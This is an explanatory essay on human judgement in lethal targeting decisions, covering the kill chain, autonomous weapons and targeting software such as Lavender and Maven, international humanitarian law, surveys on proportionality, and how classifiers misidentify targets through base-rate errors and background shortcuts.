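# Human judgement in lethal decisions: context, bias and the expectation that machines behave like people

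## Weapons that select targets and the human decisions they replace

Armed forces have long used weapons that strike without a person aiming them, such as mines, and machines now do more of the work. Some weapons use sensors and software to search for a target, recognise it and attack it. Other systems sift surveillance data and recommend people and buildings for officers to strike. Both take over part of the decision about whom or what to attack. For more than a decade, governments have debated at the United Nations in Geneva how much of that decision a person should keep. The debate involves psychologists and philosophers as well as lawyers and engineers, because it depends on what human judgement adds to such a decision and how people behave when a machine makes part of it.

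### One attack, step by step

The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. An unplanned target could be a truck carrying a rocket launcher that drives out of a wood while a surveillance drone is circling nearby.

To find a target, commanders first tell their sensor crews what to look for and where. An analyst watching the video then picks out an object, such as a truck, that seems worth a closer look. Image-recognition software can now make that selection. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), describes a platform from the American company Palantir that, by the company's account, alerts staff whenever conditions they have set are met.

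In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the truck to confirm what it is, whose it is and exactly where it stands, and they estimate how long it will stay exposed. Much of this work is comparing sources, and programs that merge satellite images, radar and intercepted messages can help. Operators then track the truck. If they lose it behind a hill, they may have to fix it again, or even find it again. Some drones can follow a moving vehicle on their own.

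Most of the judgement happens in the step the Air Force calls "target". Staff decide what effect they want on the launcher, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people and property nearby. They check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of places they may not strike, and they get approval from whoever has the authority to attack. These checks can make this the longest step. Software can rank the launcher against other targets and list possible courses of action in order of preference.

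To attack the launcher, someone confirms that it is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. An autonomous weapon needs no such order for this particular launcher. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second one. Wood and colleagues also list damage assessment among the tasks that developers could give to software in uncrewed combat aircraft.

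The steps often run in parallel and may all have to be completed within minutes. When the aircraft that spots the truck is armed, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the crew may attack without a lengthy approval. Hurried approval is therefore older than the current software. The software changes how many targets reach the approver, and American doctrine is moving to accommodate that change. In April 2026 the Defense Department approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

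### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and target profiles

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human carrying out those steps. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard" view and find versions of it at the US Defense Department, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition in the Geneva draft is close to it. Under this view, a weapon is autonomous if it picks the target itself, however simple the machine is. Landmines therefore qualify, as do missiles that home in on enemy radar, which have existed for decades.

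That definition is very broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that it might cover a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and sends them propaganda. Other definitions are more demanding. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry wrote the definition to suit the declaration. They have a related complaint about scholars who require an autonomous weapon to change its own internal rules as it operates. They argue that nobody could test such a weapon properly, so using it would be unlawful by definition, which would settle the debate in advance. This seems a good reason to keep the broad definition, which also identifies where a person stops choosing the particular target, the point that matters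 here.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves a person to approve the attack. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender system gives each person in a database a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure.

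Formally, such software is clearly distinct from a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that this distinction will not last. Software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones may soon select and engage targets in exactly the Pentagon's sense of those terms, with no person in between. The paper proposes defining that software as a weapon in its own right.

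Either kind of system needs a target profile, which is the sensor pattern or set of features that it treats as a target. The profile may be a certain type of radar signal or the outline of a tank. For Lavender, it is a pattern in a person's phone records and movements. A match with the profile does not establish that the person or object is a lawful target.

### What the user of an autonomous weapon chooses

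Israel's Harpy, a drone that dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. The crew that launches such a weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a period, but need not know which radar the enemy will switch on, or when. Which radar the drone hits, and when and where, depends on what it detects. Wood and colleagues describe the same arrangement in some anti-tank and long-range anti-ship missiles, where people set the parameters in advance and the weapon makes the final selection.

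The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons that select their own targets to complete their attacks within a time frame and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or obtain further input from its operator.

An officer who sends an autonomous drone over a wood to find a rocket launcher has approved something like "rocket launchers, in this square, for the next hour". If a second launcher pulls in beside a farmhouse forty minutes later, nobody has estimated the harm that striking it at that moment would do to the family inside. The staff had to make their checks beforehand, for the whole square and hour, from what they could guess about both. Their guess may be quite good for ten minutes over open sea, but it will be much worse for a day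 over a town.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, includes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives, which raises the question of whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. In a sense the commander approved an attack on those tanks, but did so after judging them as a group in one place. The Pentagon's definitions leave it unclear how tightly an operator must bound such a group.

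### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person has chosen or approved the target. A person is on the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while the person supervises and can stop it. People are out of the loop when the weapon does this with nobody supervising or with nobody able to step in. The Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous weapons roughly correspond to these three.

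One weapon can carry several of these labels. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. According to Just Security's article, the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its ability to do so.

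Accounts differ on whether the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, has acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes from start to finish. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

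Loop labels are also unclear when a person has little time to intervene. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area has an off switch, but *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, places it out of the loop, together with the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercept incoming missiles and rockets. All three may allow human control, but no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. Under the Pentagon's terms, a weapon counts as operator-supervised if a supervisor can override it, however few seconds the supervisor has. A loop label therefore describes one way of using a weapon, but not whether the person had the time and information to judge anything. Accounts of meaningful human control try to fill that gap.

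### Three rules that every attack must satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and binds people who use these weapons just as it binds people who use rifles. Three of its rules come up often.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, on civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and on military objectives. A rocket launcher is a military objective and a farmer's truck loaded with irrigation pipes is not, but the two may look much the same from the air.

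Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A launcher parked against a full apartment block is still a military objective, but bringing down the block to destroy the launcher may well be unlawful.

The rule of precautions in attack requires the attacker to verify the target, minimise civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a school bus stops beside the launcher after the commander has approved the attack, a crew that sees the bus would normally have to hold its fire.

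IHL also restricts the weapons themselves. Lundgren and Wood cite Article 51 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits any means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. A sufficiently unpredictable weapon would be prohibited under this rule, whatever its target profile.

### What is in use in late 2026

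Defensive systems are the least disputed. Phalanx and Iron Dome exist because missiles arrive faster than a crew can choose among them. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects, not people. The directive does not cover mines, although they fit the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon.

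Software that recommends targets is also widely used. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already used it and that the Pentagon was giving it stable, long-term funding. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has demonstrated that a team of 20 using Maven could do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

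Schogol (2026) reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement that US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is an average of one target about every three minutes. Many teams presumably shared the work, so the figure does not measure how long anyone looked at a given target. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that such approval is enough to ensure control.

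Lavender is less well documented, and most public information about it comes from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every lethal action, and has played down its targeting software as something like a glorified Excel sheet.

The CSIS paper estimates that drones conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most of these drones still depend on people, and a single strike by a piloted drone typically takes a crew of three to six. Jamming cuts the radio link, so manufacturers have added software that guides the drone through the last stretch of its flight. Such target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators used their screens to pick groups of targets at airfields deep inside Russia, and the drones could find their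 way to the aircraft even after losing the signal.

Makers' claims about this class of weapon warrant more caution. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace sells an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. That is less than it sounds. Wood and colleagues calculated that it equals a little over nine hours of footage at cinema speed, though they allow that the firm probably chose the frames with care.

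The evidence is least certain for weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target, and observers most often cite Russia's V2U. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator. The CSIS paper concludes that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but a later passage says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Part of the disagreement is over definitions. CSIS's definition of full autonomy includes planning a route and deciding how to strike, whereas the standard definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets. The V2U probably meets the standard definition, though this relies on claims by Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

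Just Security's article mentions no report that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that it has not. The Pentagon does plan an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. The command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

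## What a lawful targeting decision asks of human judgement

Even when a weapon attacks without a further order, someone must at some point have judged the attack lawful. That person has to work out who or what the target is, what destroying it would achieve, how many civilians the attack may kill, and whether any of this has changed since the commander gave the order. The relevant facts differ from one attack to the next. Much of the argument for keeping a person in the decision is based on this variety, as are doubts about how well people handle it.

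### Fighters, civilians who join in, and people out of the fight

In a war between regular armies, uniforms usually show who is a fighter. Where fighters dress like everyone else, who counts as a fighter depends on what people do. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, points out that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection only while they do so.

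A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. An observer might look for wires, notice that local drivers have stopped using the road, or learn that the village lost its water that morning. Nobody would have listed the water supply as relevant evidence beforehand, and judging the next man who digs will require different facts. The words "direct part" also need interpreting. Both a civilian who drives shells to a gun that is firing and one who cooks in a barracks help the army, but the driver is much closer to the fighting.

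The law also protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Article 36 lists people in the enemy's power, people left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is not protected. A soldier lying still in a ditch could be unconscious or taking aim. A patrol with binoculars fifty metres away can collect more information about him than a missile can in its last seconds of flight, so what counts as feasible differs between the two.

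### Recognising surrender

Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender poses a special problem for machines. He grants that a weapon might learn to find soldiers, for example by treating every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as a soldier. To recognise surrender, it must also work out whether those people have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may not share conventions.

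Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend to make this so clear to the enemy that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable.

Some soldiers fake surrender in order to attack, which lawyers call perfidy. If a machine spares everyone who raises their hands, troops can do so whenever it appears and resume firing once it has gone. But if it ignores raised hands from a unit that has faked surrender before, it may kill soldiers who are now surrendering sincerely. Sparrow adds that because a drone cannot take prisoners, soldiers who honestly surrender to one may be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops are close enough to capture them. Their enemy could then come to regard every surrender to a drone as a trick.

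Sparrow's remarks on the weakness of computer vision date from 2015 and are now dated, but his argument about intentions depends much less on the quality of the cameras. He does not claim that machines could never recognise surrender, and he leaves open how reliably they should have to do so. One possible standard is the actual record of soldiers, who often miss or ignore surrenders. Another is what armies expect of a conscientious soldier, who makes every reasonable effort to check before firing. Sparrow thinks there is also a case for demanding near-perfection from a machine, since people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should accept the soldiers' actual record as the standard, which would allow such weapons soonest.

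### What the attack is worth and what it may cost

The rocket launcher in the wood from the earlier example might be about to fire on a town, or it might have run out of rockets and be waiting for a tow. It would look the same from above in either case, but destroying it could justify a greater risk to civilians in the first. *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*, an article on the West Point site Articles of War, explains that commanders weigh how an attack supports their operations and may rely on the intelligence they have at the time, even when they are short of time or resources. That intelligence rarely consists of a single picture, and Voss points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that judgements about a target's identity and military value almost always depend on analysts' work.

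In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) stresses that commanders must exhaust precautions, such as choosing a smaller weapon or a later hour, before and during the proportionality assessment. They decide whether the remaining harm is excessive only after that, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

Officials sometimes cite a ratio of civilians to fighters killed. In December 2023 a journalist asked Jonathan Conricus, a spokesman for the Israeli military, about its estimate that it had killed two Palestinian civilians for every Hamas fighter. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that he called the ratio "tremendously positive", but allows that he may have had in mind a different legal rule, on self-defence between states. Such a ratio cannot show that an attack was proportionate under IHL,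 because it counts fighters killed over a whole campaign, whereas the IHL rule concerns the military advantage of each attack.

### What has changed since the order

Every earlier answer can go out of date. The launcher may drive off, its crew may surrender, or a family may arrive at the farmhouse. Someone or something has to notice the change, and understand that it matters, in time to cancel the attack.

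A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 am. An ally's software produced it from sixteen hours of surveillance by people the commander has never met, and gave it a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask. Four cover whether evidence independent of the AI confirms the target, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules permit the strike. The fifth is open-ended: what would the commander ask with ten more seconds? The author evidently did not expect a fixed list to cover everything that might matter.

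### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes one such decision from his own service, which *Book review* (Burt, 2018) dates to 2004. In his account, his sniper team was watching for Taliban fighters from a mountaintop near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. At daylight, the men saw that they were badly hidden. A girl of five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a long loop around them, looking at them. They heard a radio chirp and realised that she was reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left.

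The men later discussed what to do if it happened again. They thought they might catch the person and search for a radio, so they would know how much time they had. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Yet Scharre believes shooting her would have been legal, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age. He concludes that a machine programmed to follow the laws of war would have killed her.

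That conclusion is too strong. The law permits attacks on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities but does not require them, so a machine could hold its fire and still comply. Scharre also calls the girl a combatant, when at most she was a civilian who had lost her protection while she scouted. It is unclear when the men knew what she was doing. Scharre writes that they realised it "later", but according to Burt's summary of the book, they noticed the radio as she circled. If they had doubts at the time, the duty to verify counted against shooting.

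These corrections still leave a weaker claim, that someone would have had to specify when the machine should refrain from a lawful attack. A ban on shooting small children would have covered this girl, but not a frightened fifteen-year-old carrying the same radio. The Rangers also found an alternative to shooting her or letting her go. A system built to sort people into targets and non-targets has no third option unless its designers think of one.

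### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because a real first strike would have to cripple the Soviet ability to retaliate. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

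Like targeting staff, Petrov had to judge whether a clear sensor reading made sense, though he was not choosing a target and the decision to retaliate would have belonged to his superiors. He used what he knew about nuclear strategy and new equipment, none of which was in the satellite data.

An engineer could turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule that treats any launch of fewer than, say, twenty missiles as a probable error. The rule would have worked that night, but it would fail against an enemy who opened with a few missiles to kill the leadership or blind the radars. Petrov's own reasoning might have failed in the same way, and he later admitted that he had not been certain. People remember him because he was right, so his case shows what human judgement can contribute but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds.

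### The argument that rules cannot replace judgement

Many lawyers and philosophers conclude from such cases that no one could write down in advance how to make these decisions. They point first to the law's use of terms such as "excessive", "feasible" and "direct part", which have no fixed boundaries and so can apply to situations their drafters never imagined. To give a machine definite instructions, a programmer must replace each term with something measurable, and the machine will then follow that substitute. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a think tank in The Hague, describes this as a "quantification" of warfare, in which numeric thresholds replace complex legal and ethical judgements.

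Proportionality is also hard to judge because military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan explains that calculating the permitted number of deaths would mean multiplying the target's military value by some figure, and nobody can say what that figure should be.

The same visible event can be lawful in one situation and unlawful in another. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, notes that rockets which destroy civilian housing are not always an indiscriminate attack. That depends on factors such as the military objective and the information available to the attacker. According to Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, investigators may consider only what was known when the attacker decided. So nobody could sort strike videos into lawful and unlawful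 attacks just by watching them, and a machine could not learn the difference from the videos alone.

### Targets that need little context, and judgement before launch

Much of this difficulty disappears with certain targets. Scharre gives the example of an autonomous vessel hunting submarines. A large metal object deep under water is a military submarine, not a school or hospital, though it could be a friendly one. Sparrow makes a similar point about warships, fighter aircraft and radar installations, which have distinctive features and often operate far from civilians. In such places, a machine may need very little information to attack lawfully.

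This reply works well for the open sea but is weaker near land. An active radar is easy to recognise, but it may stand on the roof of an apartment block, and the attacker then still has to estimate the harm to the residents. Even at sea, a warship may be signalling surrender or rescuing shipwrecked sailors. Wood and colleagues make the general point that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

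Designers could also restrict what the weapon attacks. Sparrow examines a proposal to let it fire only at troops who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. He expects that enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting whenever the weapon came near. They would be entitled to do so, and the weapon would lose much of its military use.

Another reply is that people can exercise their judgement before launch. Scharre observes that the laws of war regulate the effects of attacks but do not require a human to make each targeting decision. If an officer knows the area and the weapon well enough, their judgement may cover whatever the weapon does afterwards. Sparrow accepts this where the question is whether enemies are surrendering, provided that the person who launches the weapon can plausibly take responsibility for checking. He is doubtful about weapons that loiter for a long time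 or have wide freedom to choose. Scharre compares a tightly limited weapon to a police dog chasing one suspect, and a weapon that searches a wide area to a stray that may attack anyone.

How well an officer can judge the relevant facts before launch depends on how quickly they change. A headquarters may keep its military value for weeks. The number of people near it changes with the time of day, and the officer can allow for that to some extent. A soldier can surrender in a second, and no one can foresee that at launch. The officer might therefore be able to settle the value of a target in advance but not the status of the people beside it.

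### How far experts agree about civilian deaths

Modern systems offer another way round the argument against rules, because they learn from examples instead of written rules. Military lawyers also learn partly from examples. *The Law of Targeting*, a study whose participants included uniformed lawyers, sets out the law briefly and then works through eight invented situations. Sparrow accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in theory recognise whatever people can. But to learn which attacks are proportionate, it would need examples on which competent judges broadly agree.

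*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), published in the *European Journal of International Law*, tested whether such agreement exists. It drew on answers from 289 academics in 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier Hebrew report by three of the researchers, describes the method more fully.

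Participants read about a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. Two weeks into the war, it has a chance to attack the enemy's military headquarters, and doing so would have considerable strategic value. In a second scenario, the target is a fairly small air base, and the enemy has two others. Both targets are close to densely populated areas, no available method would do less harm, and the chance will probably be gone by the next day. Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was could then forbid any civilian deaths, allow almost any number, name a maximum, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

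About 91 percent of the academics and 97 percent of the officers accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, compared with 74 percent of the public. The experts also mostly avoided the two extreme answers, but the maximum numbers of civilian deaths they named varied widely. The table shows the median for each group, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Group | Enemy headquarters | Small air base |
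|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, the limits for the headquarters differed by a factor of ten. A few enormous answers raised the officers' average for the same target to 11,448. Officers with and without combat experience gave similar answers, and the academics' fields made no real difference. But American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves.

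Both groups of experts responded to military value. On average, individual academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the public did not reliably do so. The researchers conclude that experts understand the principle in the abstract but cannot apply it consistently. They also report that irrelevant details, such as the order of the scenarios or an estimate of 30 deaths shown beforehand, swayed the academics but not the officers. This evidence is weak, because neither effect on the academics reaches the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in the report's table.

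The main result is also limited because only 66 academics and 99 officers named a figure for the headquarters, and they had only about a page of description. An article in Just Security had already objected to earlier surveys of this kind, arguing that the legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide and that few respondents can grasp the range of information a commander has. Dill (2015), in *"Proportionate" collateral damage and why we should care about what civilians think*, responded to critics who also complained that survey scenarios lack context and ask people to judge results instead of expectations. The later experiment partly avoids the complaint about results, because some participants judged an attack that had not yet happened.

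The lack of context is harder to dismiss. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli jurist whose reply appears in the Hebrew report, thinks participants differed partly because they guessed differently about the military advantage. One might have assumed that the enemy could replace its headquarters in a day, another that it would take a month. Real staff officers would have intelligence on this, so the experiment may exaggerate how much they would disagree. Kremnitzer also blames the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, which better intelligence would not remove.

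Amichai Cohen, a specialist in international law who also replied, rejects the search for a number. He argues that proportionality protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards. He writes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone over disproportionate harm, the accused had also failed to take precautions. Two of the researchers, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, partly agree, but believe that experts can still recognise plainly excessive attacks and that the duty to avoid unnecessary harm gives civilians further protection. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, suggests interpreting the principle through virtue ethics, which would shift attention from the correct number to the character of the person deciding.

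If Cohen is right, people can decide carefully and still arrive at widely different numbers. This variation still leaves civilians exposed, because two conscientious officers could look at the same apartment block and reach opposite conclusions. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that a machine can be trained on expert consensus, and that a human decision gives civilians a predictable level of protection.

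More recent experiments used members of the public, so they are weaker evidence about trained officers. In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments with 2,204 people in all. Participants considered a pilot deciding whether to bomb a dangerous enemy target when doing so would also kill a bystander. Few supported the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. IHL, by contrast, presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. A 2026 survey experiment, described in the Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, found that Americans preferred strikes with fewer civilian deaths even when those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed. The type of weapon also affected their judgement when casualties and effectiveness were the same.

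Software could apply the same limit on expected civilian harm every time, but somebody would have to choose that limit, and existing language models do not share one that could be adopted. In the simulations reported in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Llama 3.1 tolerated more expected civilian harm than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 generally tolerated the least.

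## How machines identify targets and where context defeats them

Before software can apply any limit on civilian harm, it has to identify the target. Most systems that do this are classifiers, programs that sort things into categories by comparing them with earlier examples. They work well when a new case resembles the examples in the ways that matter, and can fail badly when it does not. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take in far more information about a situation. Their abilities have weakened the claim that machines cannot judge context, but have not disproved it.

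### From an image to a target

Suppose a drone's camera films the rocket launcher in the wood. The classifier receives the image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. It is usually a neural network, which multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers to produce a score for each category. The multipliers are set during training, when engineers feed the network images that people have labelled and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the multipliers so that the correct category scores higher. People labelled at least four million images for Maven, the American targeting system, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

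A standard formula called softmax turns the final numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. If the network produces 4 for "rocket launcher", 2 for "cargo truck" and 0 for "bus", the scores are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the system treats an object as a target. This vehicle is a target at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also more cargo trucks. Training data cannot settle where to set it, because that depends on how many truck drivers one would put at risk to avoid missing a launcher.

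Because the scores must add up to 1, the network cannot output "none of these" unless engineers add that option. Given a picture of a combine harvester, this network would still divide its scores among launcher, truck and bus.

### Scoring people from their records

Software that scores people works much the same way, but its inputs are records, such as whom a person calls and how often they move house. Engineers can train it on the records of people analysts already believe to be fighters, and it then gives high scores to people with similar records. Any prejudice in the analysts' judgements carries over into the scores.

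Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier, reportedly counts frequent changes of address towards a person's score. Changing address does not make someone a fighter, whereas a tank's shape is part of what makes it a tank. The score therefore relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to accompany what the army wants to know. Frequent moves may be a useful sign in peacetime, but they mean very little once bombing has driven much of a city's population from their homes.

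Proxies also pick out people with ordinary reasons to be in touch with fighters, such as their sisters, doctors and landlords. And a person's legal status can change without it showing up in a month of phone data, for example when a civilian stops taking part in hostilities or wounds leave a fighter defenceless.

Mistakes are also harder to catch when a system identifies fighters from phone records. An analyst can usually tell from the image whether a classifier has correctly marked a tank, but nobody can tell from a phone record alone that its owner is a fighter.

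### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 1,000 are fighters. A system scores everyone and correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000, or 4,950 people, so only about 15 percent of the 5,850 people it flags are fighters.

The result is this poor because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1. If fighters make up a share *p* of the population, and the system catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the share of flags that are right is

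*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies the formula to four cases. In each, the system scores 100,000 people and catches 90 percent of the fighters.

| Fighters | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

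With 1,000 fighters, the system can wrongly flag at most about one civilian in a thousand if 90 percent of its flags are to be right. With only 100 fighters, even that error rate is too high. An army can improve the odds by scoring a smaller group in which fighters are more common, or by requiring a second source. If a second system with the same error rates (90 and 5 percent) checked everyone flagged in the first case, about 77 percent of the people flagged by both would be fighters. This figure assumes that the two systems err independently, which is unlikely if both use data from the same phone.

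A claim that a system is "90 percent accurate" is therefore almost useless by itself. In the first case, the system catches 90 percent of fighters, but only 15 percent of its flags are right. It classifies 95 percent of the population correctly, while a system that flagged nobody would classify 99 percent correctly.

In war, people seldom know the true rates. The number of fighters is an intelligence estimate. To measure how often a system wrongly flags civilians, analysts need a large group of people they know from another source to be civilians. Even if the system flagged none of 3,000 such people, the analysts could be only about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.1 percent. Those 3,000 would probably also be easier to classify than the people the army is unsure about.

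Strikes do not supply the missing data either. Investigators often cannot establish who the dead were, and fighters the system missed may never be noticed. Fighters also change their phones and habits when they suspect what the enemy is looking for, so last month's error rates may no longer apply.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Error rates also change with the place and the sensor. Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Researchers have long tested vehicle-recognition programs on MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles. More than half of the studies in this field still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger set showing 40 types of civilian vehicle. Modern neural networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99 percent of MSTAR images.

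Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a narrow frame of ground without the vehicle. A network given only these frames still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. MSTAR's training and test images share the same surroundings, so the network could learn the ground instead of the vehicle. On the newer set, a network scored 63 percent without the vehicles, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

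This shortcut causes errors when the surroundings change. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, and it recognised 97 percent of the images from those places that it had not trained on. It recognised only 23 percent in a factory area, a city and a wood. When the network was trained and tested on the vehicles alone, without the background, that figure rose to 31 percent, so the new backgrounds explain only a small part of the drop. A network already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and did no better in the new places.

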